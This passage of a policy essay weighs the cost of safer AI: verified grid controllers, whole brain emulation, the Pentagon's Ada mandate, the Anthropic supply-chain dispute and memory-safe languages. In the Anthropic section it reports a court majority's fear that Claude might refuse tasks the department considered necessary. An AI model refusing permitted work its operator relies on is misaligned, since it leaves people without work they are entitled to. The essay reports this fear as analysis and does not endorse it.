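These objections are much weaker for an electricity grid, where engineers know the physics and already collect measurements. But they point to costs that would remain even if the method worked:

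- Data on the starting conditions. The system has to know which lines are working, how much charge the batteries hold and how much electricity rooftop solar panels are producing. Where sensors are missing, the model has to allow for more possibilities, and the gatekeeper will refuse more actions.
- Upkeep of the model. Dalrymple lists keeping network models up to date, for instance with new rooftop solar panels, as a task in itself. AI may repair the proof quickly after a change, but somebody still has to notice the change, measure it and audit the new model.
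- Inspection of the machine. A proof is useful only if the installed controller is the one the proof describes. Hardware that reveals tampering would help, but a customer who uses an AI system over the internet has no easy way to check which system is answering.

The first two penalties would grow quickly in a business that changes often. Changes in its suppliers, products and customers can make the structure of the model wrong, not just its numbers. A power grid, by contrast, gains new equipment every week but is still governed by the same physical laws.

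### Where unreliable AI cannot be used at all

The penalties so far are all measured against an unverified AI system that the buyer could use instead. Dalrymple argues that this is the wrong comparison in fields where failure has severe consequences, because buyers there find AI too unreliable to use at all, and a guarantee would let them use it for the first time. He expects this to apply to much of business as well as to safety-critical work, and names entertainment, media, advertising and sales as the areas where reliability matters less.

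In the grid example, the verified controller saves 8% and the unverified one saves 12%. If the operator refuses to let unverified AI control the grid, the alternative to the verified controller is saving nothing, so the alignment tax is negative, as it was for some users of CompCert. The savings must still cover the cost of the modelling. If the modelling cost £50 million and the grid cost £1 billion a year to run, an 8% saving would recover the money in about seven and a half months.

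This advantage lasts only as long as buyers keep unverified AI out. If unverified AI worked well for several years in similar industries, the operator might decide to trust it, and the verified controller would again be four percentage points behind. Dalrymple set his programme a harder goal that would avoid this problem, which was to produce a verified controller that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation and also copes better when something goes wrong. ARIA has since changed its plans for the programme. A company selling a general-purpose assistant could not rely on the advantage even at first, because its customers already use unverified AI.

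## Could whole brain emulation compete with machine-learning AI?

A guaranteed-safe system is weakest at tasks that nobody can model mathematically, such as giving advice on a dispute. A whole brain emulation would not have this weakness, because it should be able to do whatever the copied person could. But on one detailed estimate, an hour of an emulation's thought would cost at least 40 times as much as an hour of a senior worker's time. Emulations will also probably arrive after AI that can do the same work for far less money.

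### Would an emulation be safe?

The main argument that emulations would be safe is that developers would not have to work out how to give them human values, because the person they copied already has them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a proposal by Eth, who thought emulation was probably the best path to safe general AI, especially if researchers copied unusually moral people. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) adds that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and they cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore the world safely and can cooperate.

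One objection is that an emulated person might act less morally than the original, because good behaviour depends on circumstances and the emulation's environment and abilities would be very different. No one has yet faced the temptations that come with being able to copy themselves and think several times faster than everyone else.

Another objection is that a small copying error could change someone's character. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* notes that common antidepressants alter how people process emotions and some sedatives impair memory, although both act through small chemical changes. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might seem normal in a short conversation but become less like the original over several weeks. According to the essay, it is quite possible that the result would be effectively drunk or insane.

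Researchers may also be unable to choose whom they copy, at least at first. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would have no particular person's memories or personality. Eth's idea of copying someone unusually moral would require more advanced technology. Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, took up the subject mainly to reduce the risks of AI. He is now less certain that it would help, because AI is developing so quickly.

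The essay also argues that developers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and will have put far more effort into testing it. This is a little unfair to emulations, which would also run on computers, so developers could record every simulated neuron, restart the emulation from a saved state and test it in thousands of situations. They would not understand most of what they recorded, but they don't have strong assurance about frontier models either. The more serious problem is that an emulation would only start with human values, and developers would still have to show that it had kept them.

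### Scanning a brain

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008, when the idea was largely theoretical. Zanichelli and colleagues use it as a baseline for measuring progress. The two main tasks in emulating a brain are scanning it to find which neurons connect to which, and how strongly, and learning the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change over time. In a machine-learning model, the scan would correspond to the weights, and the rules would correspond to the program that runs and trains the model.

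Scanning a brain destroys it, because technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes.

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and perhaps 170 trillion synapses, the connections between them. If each synapse takes about 100 bits to describe, the wiring diagram would take up about two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. The images that software extracts the diagram from would take up about a million times as much space.

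Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for a worm with about 300 neurons and a fruit fly with about 140,000. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm in the 1980s to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a cost of about one cent per neuron. The largest human sample scanned in enough detail to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron, and the first release contained only 104 corrected cells. At that rate, correcting all the neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours.

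AI is already reducing this work. According to Schons, a Google tool called PATHFINDER cuts human correction by a factor of about 80. The same reduction applied to the estimate for a human brain would still leave almost four billion hours, or about two million years of full-time work, so software would have to do nearly all of the correction.

Researchers can also use expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue with a polymer like the one in nappies until ordinary light microscopes can show its synapses. It lets them stain particular proteins that electron microscopes cannot tell apart. Those proteins help determine how a synapse behaves, so they matter for the second task as well.

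### Learning how neurons change

Neuroscientists have good equations for how a neuron responds over a few milliseconds, but learning is much harder to model. Synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and the brain forms new ones and removes old ones over days and weeks. Detailed imaging destroys the tissue, so researchers cannot use it on the same synapses before and after they change.

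Most simulations therefore leave out long-term learning. According to the essay, an emulation without it would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. Such an emulation could answer a simple question, but it could not do an office job, because it would not remember what its colleagues had told it that morning.

Researchers also lack near-complete recordings of brain activity. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90% of the neurons individually at the same time. The best recordings of the worm cover about half of its neurons for a few minutes. In one study of people undergoing brain surgery, a probe recorded up to about 100 neurons at once. For large brains, researchers will therefore have to infer what neurons do from their structure. There is some evidence that this can work, since one team found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex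 reliably predicts its strength.

Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* proposes a sensible test for a simulated worm. It should react as the real worm would when poked or exposed to light, and it should not become less accurate over time. No simulation has fully passed such a test, although the worm's wiring has been public for almost four decades. Schons replies, fairly, that the worm is unusually hard to record because it twists and swings its head as it crawls. But the best fruit fly model is also very limited. It reproduces feeding and grooming with most of the simulated brain silenced to prevent interference, and it cannot fly or learn.

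Schons gives these rough estimates for a first emulation:

| Brain | Neurons | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or young zebrafish | 100,000 to 140,000 | About $100 million | In three to eight years |
| Mouse | 70 million | About $1 billion | 2030s |
| Human | 86 billion | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s |

He calls the mouse and human figures optimistic, and both depend on a fly-sized emulation working first. Either emulation could easily cost ten times as much. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer.

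Even so, the development cost would probably not prevent adoption. Companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and a government could pay for the research once, as a research centre did for seL4. The essay gives an even more optimistic estimate for scanning, which might cost about $4 billion for a human brain. That figure assumes a combination of microscopes and tissue preparation that nobody has yet built. Schons's simple extrapolation from current prices gives about $100 billion for a first human wiring diagram, and the essay's own estimate for scanning with electron microscopes is similar.

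### What would an emulation cost to run?

Running costs are a bigger obstacle, because users would pay them for every hour of thought. The essay works through these costs in detail, but it is a post on the online forum LessWrong, and an AI model wrote most of the appendices that contain the calculations. The arithmetic is simple enough for readers to check.

The calculation starts with a fairly detailed simulation that treats each neuron as five connected compartments and updates everything 10,000 times a second. The number of calculations per second is

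synapses: 8.0 × 10⁴ × 1.7 × 10¹⁴ = 1.36 × 10¹⁹

neurons: 3.45 × 10⁶ × 8.6 × 10¹⁰ = 0.03 × 10¹⁹

which comes to about 1.4 × 10¹⁹. Synapses account for 98% of it. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies use, can do about 67 trillion calculations of this kind per second, so the simulation would need about 210,000 of them.

That number is too low in some ways. Adding long-term learning roughly doubles the computation. The chips also have to fetch the data for every synapse 10,000 times a second, and the essay estimates that this alone would require 400,000 to a million chips.

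However, neurons in the cortex typically fire only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of the synapse updates change nothing. A better program would update a synapse only when a signal reached it. By the essay's estimate, this would reduce total computation by a factor of 10 to 50, and using less precise numbers would double the speed. The requirement would then fall to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ calculations per second.

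Memory becomes the limit at this point, because the program has to store the state of every synapse, even idle ones. An emulation that can learn needs about 3.5 petabytes, or the memory of about 44,000 H100 chips at 80 gigabytes each. The essay gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents (each equal to one H100 in computing capacity), with a central figure of 20,000.

At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. By the essay's estimate, the emulation could run at up to five times human speed, so an hour of human-equivalent thought would cost between $8,000 at that speed and $40,000 at human speed. It could not go much faster, because all the chips have to finish each step before any of them can start the next. At five times human speed, each step can take at most 20 millionths of a second, and calculating the neurons' behaviour takes about 11 of those.

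Suppose that a person needs three hours to write a 2,000-word memo:

| Writer | Cost of the memo |
|---|---|
| Senior worker at $200 an hour | $600 |
| Emulation at five times human speed | $24,000 |
| Emulation at human speed | $120,000 |
| Language model at $10 to $30 per million tokens | 3 to 9 cents |

The last figure counts only the memo's roughly 3,000 tokens. A model that reasons first, or reads a lot of background material, would use many more. If it used a hundred times as many, the memo would cost $3 to $9, and the faster emulation would still cost more than 2,000 times as much. The chips for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a frontier model at once.

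### How far can the estimate be trusted?

The essay's starting figures match those of neuroscientists. The online edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says a human-scale simulation needs about 10¹⁹ calculations per second and one to three petabytes of memory. The essay took its figures for each neuron and synapse from the report's data, so the match is not independent confirmation.

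The number of synapses matters most because it determines how much memory the emulation needs. The report gives a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. The essay's 170 trillion seems reasonable, because the best estimate for the neocortex alone is 164 trillion and one simulation of the cerebellum, which contains most of the other neurons, used 5.4 trillion. But if the true number were 1,000 trillion, an emulation would need about 118,000 chips and cost $235,000 an hour.

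Other assumptions make the estimate optimistic. The central figure of 20,000 chips depends on deleting some of the weakest synapses to save memory, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation would still work afterwards. If it did not, the cost would be about $80,000 an hour. The essay also implies that 20 electron microscopes have already scanned a whole mouse brain in about four years. Schons describes this as a projection by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, and puts the time at about five years. This affects the cost of scanning but not of running an emulation.

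Existing brain simulations are much less efficient than the essay's target. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 chips. They estimated the wiring from a coarse scan of one researcher's brain and included fewer than a third as many synapses as the essay assumes. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, mainly because the chips had to wait for messages from one another. To reach even human speed, engineers would have to overcome those delays in a more complicated model.

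Newer hardware would help. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, so an emulation would need less than a third as many of these chips, although each costs more. The estimate of $40,000 an hour could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Even if the true cost were a tenth of that, an hour of human-equivalent thought would still cost $800 to $4,000, at least four times what the senior worker costs.

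### Could emulations become much cheaper?

One way to save computation is to model each neuron as a single point, which takes roughly a hundred times less computation than modelling it as several compartments. The essay predicts little benefit from this because neurons account for only 2% of the calculations, but that is their share before the program stops updating idle synapses. Afterwards, on the essay's own figures, their share is about 85%.

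Simpler neurons could therefore make an emulation considerably faster, but they would not reduce the number of chips, which depends on the memory needed for synapses. The upper limit is close to 100 times human speed, because each step would then have to finish in about the time a message takes to travel between chips. At that speed, an hour of thought would cost $400, still twice the price of the worker. We also don't yet know whether an emulation with such simple neurons would behave like the person. Experiments on flies and fish could help answer that within a few years.

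Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 how much computation would be enough to match what the human brain can do. His central figure was 10¹⁵ calculations per second, hundreds of times less than the detailed simulation needs. By the essay's measure of chip speed, that would take about 15 H100s, or $30 an hour, less than the worker costs.

But Carlsmith estimated the computation needed to do what the brain does, not to copy a particular brain. His estimate suggests that some program could match a person using that much computation, and an ordinary AI system might be such a program. An emulation that used so little would have to leave out almost everything that makes a detailed emulation need more. Researchers don't know which details carry the person's values, so they don't know which ones to keep.

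Distillation might produce a program that needs less computing power without that knowledge. Developers would run the full emulation, record what it did and train an ordinary neural network to do the same. The network might learn quickly if they could train it on the activity of each brain region, but much more slowly if they had only the emulation's words and actions.

The recordings might be affordable for a frontier developer. At five times human speed, an emulation would live through a year in about ten weeks, at a cost of $70 million. A harder problem is that the network might no longer resemble the person after months of new experiences, which may be when their values matter most. According to the essay, distillation should work reasonably well for the next few seconds of behaviour, but this is much less certain over long periods. Producing the data could also be unethical, because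 developers might be putting a conscious person through years of experience just to train a network.

Distillation would also weaken the argument for safety. A network that reproduced only the outputs would be a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary, and developers would have to test its values much as they test those of any other AI model. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests a more direct method, fine-tuning existing AI systems on brain data. This would probably carry a much smaller alignment tax, because the product would still be a machine-learning model and nobody would have to build an emulation first. But it would also offer less assurance that the model's values were human.

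### Copying the best workers

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known case for emulations as workers in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). Training a human expert takes decades, but a company could copy an existing emulation of one for the price of the hardware. Companies would keep making copies as long as a copy's work was worth more than its running cost. Competition between copies would push their wages down to roughly that cost, and emulations would replace people in most jobs.

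Hanson's argument depends on low running costs. To cost no more than a worker paid $200 an hour, an emulation at human speed could use only 100 chips at current prices, and one at five times human speed could use 500. Costs therefore have to fall by a factor of 40 to 200. If chip prices halved every two years, that would take about 11 to 15 years.

Some people's time is valuable enough to justify a higher price. A company cannot hire a second copy of its best scientist, but it might pay $8,000 an hour for an emulation of that scientist if the discoveries were worth more. This is an advantage over human labour, though it requires emulating a particular person, which Schons does not expect at first.

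Hanson also assumed that emulations would arrive before other AI could do most human work. They would then compete mainly with people, and would sell if they cost less than human workers. If human-level AI comes first, emulations have to be cheaper or better than that AI to sell.

### The date problem

The essay predicts artificial general intelligence within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, while Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. If the essay is right, human-level AI will do much of the research on emulation.

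Some of the remaining work would still take time, because it involves living cells and physical tissue:

- Learning the rules would take 3 to 12 months. Neurons grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and researchers would need at least two batches.
- Testing the method on a mouse would take 2 to 4 months.
- Scanning and reconstructing a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months, with thousands of microscopes working in parallel.

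These steps mostly have to happen in sequence, so they would take 7 to 20 months in total if nothing goes badly wrong. A cautious team might also want to test the method on monkeys before destroying a human brain. Schons doubts that AI would speed up the work that much, because dozens of steps depend on earlier ones and any of them could fail.

Spending more money now may not help much. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so the field could not absorb a very large sum quickly. The essay estimates that $100 million spent before human-level AI arrives would bring a human emulation forward by three to nine days. The estimate is little more than a guess, but the reason for it is plausible. Learning the rules is the slowest step, and researchers may not be able to make much progress on it without very capable AI.

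The order of arrival also affects cost. An AI system that can work out how a brain learns can presumably do most of the office work and research that people would want from an emulation. It would probably cost no more than a person's wages, because otherwise companies would not use it widely. It would also have at least several more months to improve while the emulation was being built. Developers could try to keep up by making the emulation smarter, but this would change the brain far more than a drug does, and they could no longer assume that it had the original person's values.

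That leaves buyers who specifically want a human mind. A government, for example, might want a trusted adviser to do a year's work in a hurry. At five times human speed, an emulation of the adviser could do 2,000 hours of thinking in about 17 days for $16 million, which a government could easily afford. However, the living adviser could start immediately with AI assistance, and would not have to die for the scan. According to the essay, emulations therefore have their best chance in a world that has stopped developing other advanced AI.

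## Can government purchasing make a safer technology standard? The case of Ada

If a safer kind of AI attracted too few customers, a government might create demand by refusing to buy anything else. The US Department of Defense tried this with Ada, a programming language it created in the 1970s and later required for most of its software. By the mid-1990s the department had about 50 million lines of Ada in weapons and other critical systems, but few programmers outside defence, aviation and similar fields used the language.

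### One language instead of 450

The department wanted Ada mainly to control costs. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), an expert committee's review of the policy, reports that the total cost of the department's computer systems rose by 51% between 1968 and 1973, although hardware was getting much cheaper. The department's software used at least 450 languages and dialects, according to a widely cited estimate. Often only the company that had written a system could maintain it, so the department had to keep paying that company.

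In 1976 the department began to require an approved language unless a project could show that another would be more cost-effective. However, it found that no existing language was good enough for embedded systems, the computers built into machines such as aircraft and missiles. Embedded systems accounted for more than half of its software spending. The department therefore drew up requirements with its contractors and outside experts and compared several prototype languages. It released Ada in 1980, and Ada became an official standard in 1983.

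That year the department required Ada for all new mission-critical software, though a project could apply for a waiver to use one of several older languages. Many contracts still went to projects that used other languages, partly because Ada's tools were not ready. A directive in 1987 extended the requirement to most of the department's software. Outside weapons, intelligence and command systems, a project could get a waiver to use another approved language if that would cost less over the software's lifetime.

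### What made Ada safer?

Ada helps a compiler find mistakes before a program runs. For example, a programmer can declare that altitudes in feet and altitudes in metres are different types of number. If someone later adds one to the other, the compiler rejects the program.

Other checks happen while the program runs. A programmer can state that a compass heading must lie between 0 and 359. If a calculation produces 400, the program raises an error and can switch to a backup routine. A program in C, the main rival language, would normally carry on with the wrong number. An Ada program also raises an error if it tries to access the eleventh item in a list of ten, whereas a C program may read or overwrite whatever the computer has stored next to the list.

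Ada's packages are most useful on large projects. A package separates what it offers the rest of the program from how it works inside, and the rest of the program cannot change its internal data. Two contractors can therefore agree on how their packages will connect, and the compiler can check that they fit together before either has written most of the code. Ada also has built-in support for running several tasks at once. The 1995 version reduces the risk that an urgent task, such as steering a missile, will wait indefinitely for a less urgent one that is using the same data.

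SPARK is a restricted version of Ada that adds formal verification. It leaves out or limits features that make proofs difficult, so a verifier can show before the program runs that, for example, a heading will never leave its permitted range. A team can use SPARK for the most critical part of a program and ordinary Ada for the rest, which makes SPARK much easier to adopt than an alignment moonshot that would replace the whole basis of a product.

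### Did Ada reduce errors and costs?

The most careful comparison is Zeigler's *Comparing Development Costs of C and Ada* (1995). Zeigler's company, Rational Software, had about ten years of records on a set of programming tools that contained more than a million lines each of C and Ada. Ada needed about 16% more lines for the same feature. After a correction for this, C cost 1.37 times as much per feature and had 5.9 times as many defects.

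Zeigler also checked whether the C programmers had been less able or had worked on harder tasks. He concluded that they had not, and the National Research Council found his argument persuasive. But the programmers on both sides were unusually experienced, and the product was a set of tools for writing Ada, so the company had a commercial interest in the result. The council's committee also included representatives of two firms that sold Ada products, one of them Rational.

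The committee collected several other comparisons:

| Projects | Cost per line | Defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Compilers and tools (Zeigler) | Ada $6.60, C $10.50 | Ada 0.10, C 0.68 |
| NASA engineering software | Ada 40% cheaper than Fortran for the same functions | Ada 2.1, Fortran 4.8 |
| Embedded weapons software | Ada $150, C $175 | Ada 0.3, C 0.8, C++ 0.6 |
| Military information systems | Ada $30, C $25, C++ $25 | Ada 3, C 6, C++ 4 |

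The last two rows come from a private database that outsiders could not check. Ada had fewer defects in every row but was not always cheaper. In another private dataset on telecommunications software, C++ was cheaper than Ada and slightly less prone to defects. Boeing chose Ada voluntarily and used it for 70% of the new code on its 777 airliner. It found no correlation between the language a system was written in and the number of problems it had.

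The committee concluded that Ada probably made software more reliable, but that the evidence on cost was too weak to show a clear advantage. Both Zeigler and NASA found that other factors, such as design methods and testing, mattered more than the language. When NASA's Fortran teams copied the Ada teams' methods for reusing code, they made comparable savings, although their programs still had more defects. A rule that requires one part of good engineering may therefore achieve less than its supporters hope, because a careless team can comply with it.

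### How projects avoided the mandate

Many projects within the department ignored the rule. In 1994 Ada accounted for only 33% of the mission-critical code in languages of its generation. Another 37% was in other approved languages, and 22% was in C, which the department had never approved. Some of the non-Ada code was older than the mandate or exempt from it, but probably not all of it, since the army, navy and air force had granted only 31 waivers between them since 1992.

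Officials approved most requests for waivers, but according to the National Research Council, many managers feared that even asking would reflect badly on them. Some therefore used other languages without permission, and others used Ada where it was a poor choice. Route Fifty's *Unlock Ada's grip on DOD, report urges* (1996) reports that no Pentagon official had cracked down on developers who skipped the waiver.

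The officials who granted waivers could handle a few requests a year, but they lacked the expertise to judge all the requests that strict enforcement would have brought. A government that required guaranteed-safe AI would need far more expertise, because its officials would have to assess world models and specifications as well as the choice of a tool.

### Why did Ada not spread further?

Evasion explains why Ada was less common in military software than the rules implied, but not why civilian companies, which were free to choose, mostly chose other languages. By one estimate, Ada accounted for about 2% of applications in the United States. In an informal count of job advertisements in two newspapers in 1996, fewer than 3% of the references to programming languages and tools were to Ada, compared with more than 23% each for C and C++.

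Poor early tools were probably an important cause. The first Ada compilers were slow, unreliable and expensive, and good ones did not appear until several years after the language's release. Many organisations evaluated Ada in the mid-1980s, rejected it and invested in other languages. By 1996 Ada's compilers were as good as those of its rivals, and one was free, but these organisations were unwilling to reconsider. Ada had become performance-competitive only after its rivals had built up a large advantage in trained programmers and compatible products.

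That advantage tended to reinforce itself. Universities preferred to teach languages employers wanted, and employers preferred languages graduates knew. Only six of the top 53 American computer science programmes offered courses in Ada. Vendors of databases and graphical interfaces usually supported C first, and an Ada version could follow months or years later at a higher price. A programmer who thought Ada was the better language could still sensibly choose C.

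The military's shrinking share of the market made this harder to reverse. The department was a dominant buyer of software when it designed Ada. It was still a large buyer in the 1990s, but the commercial market had grown enormously. Military demand could support a few specialist suppliers, but it was too small to make most other companies train their staff in Ada or adapt their products to it. Ada was also harder to obtain because the department aimed its tools at its own contractors and the government restricted exports of the technology.

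There is less evidence that resentment of the mandate was decisive. Nextgov's *Report suggests DOD limit Ada use* (1996) calls the mandate "often unpopular", and the journalist John Keller quotes a Rational executive who thought that relaxing it would help Ada by reducing engineers' hostility. But civilian companies never had to obey the mandate. In one survey, only a fifth of the people who chose languages for such companies were familiar with Ada's characteristics, so most had probably not thought about Ada enough to resent it. Ada's military image may have done more harm among academics, who had helped to popularise other languages. Rust, a newer language with strong safety checks, later attracted programmers without such a mandate.

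Most civilian buyers also had less to gain from Ada, because an occasional crash in office software is annoying, while one in a flight-control system can kill people. Ada did better in fields where failure had serious consequences, including commercial aviation, process control and medical instruments. This suggests that the mandate sped up adoption where Ada was already attractive but could not make it attractive elsewhere.

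### The cost of being the only large customer

The committee recommended that the department keep the requirement for "warfighting" software, such as weapon control and electronic warfare, and drop it for everything else. Some contractors wanted to end the requirement entirely. The Aerospace Industries Association said its members had all benefited from Ada, but argued that developers should be free to choose. The committee thought giving developers that choice would be risky for weapons, because a contractor could win a contract with a cheap but fragile program and the department's staff might not know enough to reject it.

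Keeping the requirement would also cost money. The department planned to cut its support for Ada from about $10 million a year to almost nothing by the end of 1997, because it believed the market would maintain the language. The National Research Council disagreed and advised the department to spend about $15 million a year or drop the requirement. Keller reports that Emmett Paige, the senior official responsible for the policy, who had firmly supported the requirement until then, recommended that the department adopt the council's proposals.

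Spending $15 million a year to support Ada was reasonable given the rough cost of replacing it. If replacing a line of Ada cost $175, as the figure for C in embedded weapons suggests, rewriting 50 million lines would cost $8.75 billion, enough to pay for almost 600 years of support. The department had replaced its dependence on hundreds of obscure languages with dependence on one that might not survive without its money.

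The same could happen to a government that adopted a safer kind of AI that few others wanted. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on mainstream AI and improve it every few months, so the government might have to pay for a separate research programme and data centres by itself to keep its AI close to the frontier. That would cost far more than the compilers, libraries and training needed to keep a programming language usable.

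### How much influence does the government have over AI companies?

Government purchases probably matter less to frontier developers than the Pentagon's did to software companies in the 1970s. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) puts the value of Anthropic's Pentagon contract at up to $200 million. Even if the department spent all of that in one year, it would be only 1% of revenue for a company that took in $20 billion that year. Other agencies buy AI too, but government demand would have to be many times larger than this contract to give a developer a strong commercial reason to rebuild its product.

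A government can increase its influence by setting rules for its suppliers. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, it barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's models in their work for the department. In principle, it could favour safety with a similar rule, such as requiring contractors to use only verified AI to control weapons. This would reach many more buyers than the department's own contracts, but it would be harder to police than the Ada mandate, which the department did not enforce even on its own projects.

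American purchasing rules do not yet require anything close to a safety guarantee. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, introduced a contract clause for language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026), its main protections include encryption, activity logs and a ban on training models with government data. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds that suppliers must make "reasonable efforts" to ensure accuracy, and the government may test a model for safety and suspend its use at any time.

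Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that the clause covers AI the government buys, but not AI a contractor uses internally. A developer could therefore satisfy it with a special government service and leave its main product unchanged. The right to test for safety is more promising, because agencies could make the tests stricter as verification improved. But agencies would need staff who could design such tests, and they would have to be willing to stop using a model that failed.

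Another set of rules concerns political neutrality. A White House memo of December 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and to make compliance a condition of payment. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), the Pentagon issued standard contract language for these principles in October 2026. The government is clearly willing to use its purchases to change how AI behaves, but so far it has not prioritized proof or protection against catastrophe.

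### When the buyer wants fewer restrictions

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used its buying power to oppose limits the company had set for safety and ethical reasons. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's account. The department started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. In September it insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

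The department did not accept those two limits. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March the department notified Anthropic that it was a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions in court.

The courts have disagreed. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* notes that she thought the department could still choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions". But the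 majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. The dissenting judge argued that a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions was not the kind of risk the law covered, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026: *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings before.

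The case does not show that the Pentagon is indifferent to whether AI works as intended. Unreliable weapons endanger its forces, which is one reason it was willing to pay for Ada. A requirement that AI follow its operator's instructions would serve the department's own interests, as the Ada mandate did. Anthropic's limits mainly protected other people, and the department thought they made the AI less reliable.

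A guaranteed-safe system could run into the same conflict, because its gatekeeper would block any action it could not prove acceptable. The department might tolerate this if it wrote the specification itself. But that specification could allow the two uses Anthropic had ruled out, and the system could follow it perfectly.

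## What moved programmers towards memory-safe languages?

Large software companies have adopted Rust without a mandate like the Pentagon's for Ada. Rust is memory-safe, meaning it rules out common errors in how a program uses the computer's memory. Google, which has published the most detailed figures, found that Rust made its software much safer and saved its programmers time. But memory errors had been causing serious problems since the 1980s, and partial remedies were available for most of that time.

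### What is a memory error?

Suppose a C program reserves ten slots of memory for a username, and the next slot records whether the user is an administrator. If a visitor types eleven characters and the programmer forgot to check the length, the eleventh overwrites the administrator setting. Engineers call this a buffer overflow. Another common error is "use after free", in which a program gives up a piece of memory and later uses it again, even though the computer may have put something else there.

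Attackers search for such errors by feeding a program strange inputs until one crashes it. They then work out what a specially designed input could do, according to *Software Memory Safety* (2023), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA). In the worst case, such an input gives them control of the whole system. *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and allied governments, gives the example of an image file that secretly lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

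Memory errors cause most serious security flaws in software written in C and C++. Microsoft's *What if we could eliminate an entire class of vulnerabilities* (2019) attributes about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company catalogues each year to these errors. *Memory safety*, from the Chromium project behind Google's Chrome browser, also attributes about 70% of 912 serious bugs since 2015 to them. Half of Chrome's memory errors were use-after-free bugs.

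Companies had tried hard to reduce memory errors without changing languages. Microsoft gave its programmers training, coding rules and bug-finding tools, yet Microsoft (2019) found that the share of vulnerabilities due to memory errors had stayed almost the same for over a decade. Other defences make these errors harder to exploit, for example by moving a program's data to unpredictable places in memory, but attackers have repeatedly found ways around them.

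### Garbage collection and its cost

The older remedy is to use a language that manages memory automatically, such as Java, Python or C#. Most of these languages use a garbage collector, which looks for data the program can no longer reach and frees its memory while the program runs. The collector never frees data the program could still use, so use-after-free errors cannot happen. These languages also check that every list access is within bounds, as Ada does.

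Both protections slow the program down. The collector also uses extra memory and may interrupt the program at an inconvenient moment. The NSA says that checking every access slows programs considerably, but gives no figure. It adds that careful C programmers have to write similar checks themselves, so the real difference in speed may be smaller than it looks.

Many programmers accepted this drawback. By 2019, many teams at Microsoft were writing new customer features in C# and similar languages. But Microsoft considered C++ essential for some software because it is very fast, uses little memory and runs predictably. Operating systems and browsers contain a lot of this kind of code, and they are especially attractive to attackers because they also handle data from strangers.

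### How Rust avoids most of the cost

Rust, which came from the browser maker Mozilla, does much of the checking before the program runs. Every piece of data has one owner, which is a variable in some part of the program. When that part finishes, the program frees the data exactly once. Other parts can borrow the data, but the program compiles only if the compiler can show that no borrower will use the data after the owner has gone.

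Suppose one function deletes a photo from memory and another later tries to display it. A C compiler will usually accept this, and the program may display whatever now occupies that memory. A Rust compiler rejects it, so the programmer has to fix the mistake before the program can run. Rust doesn't need a garbage collector, because the compiler determines where to free each piece of data.

The ownership rules do not prevent buffer overflows, so Rust checks most accesses to a list while the program runs, skipping those the compiler can tell in advance are safe. These checks take some time, but Rust leaves far less work to the running program than a language with garbage collection does.

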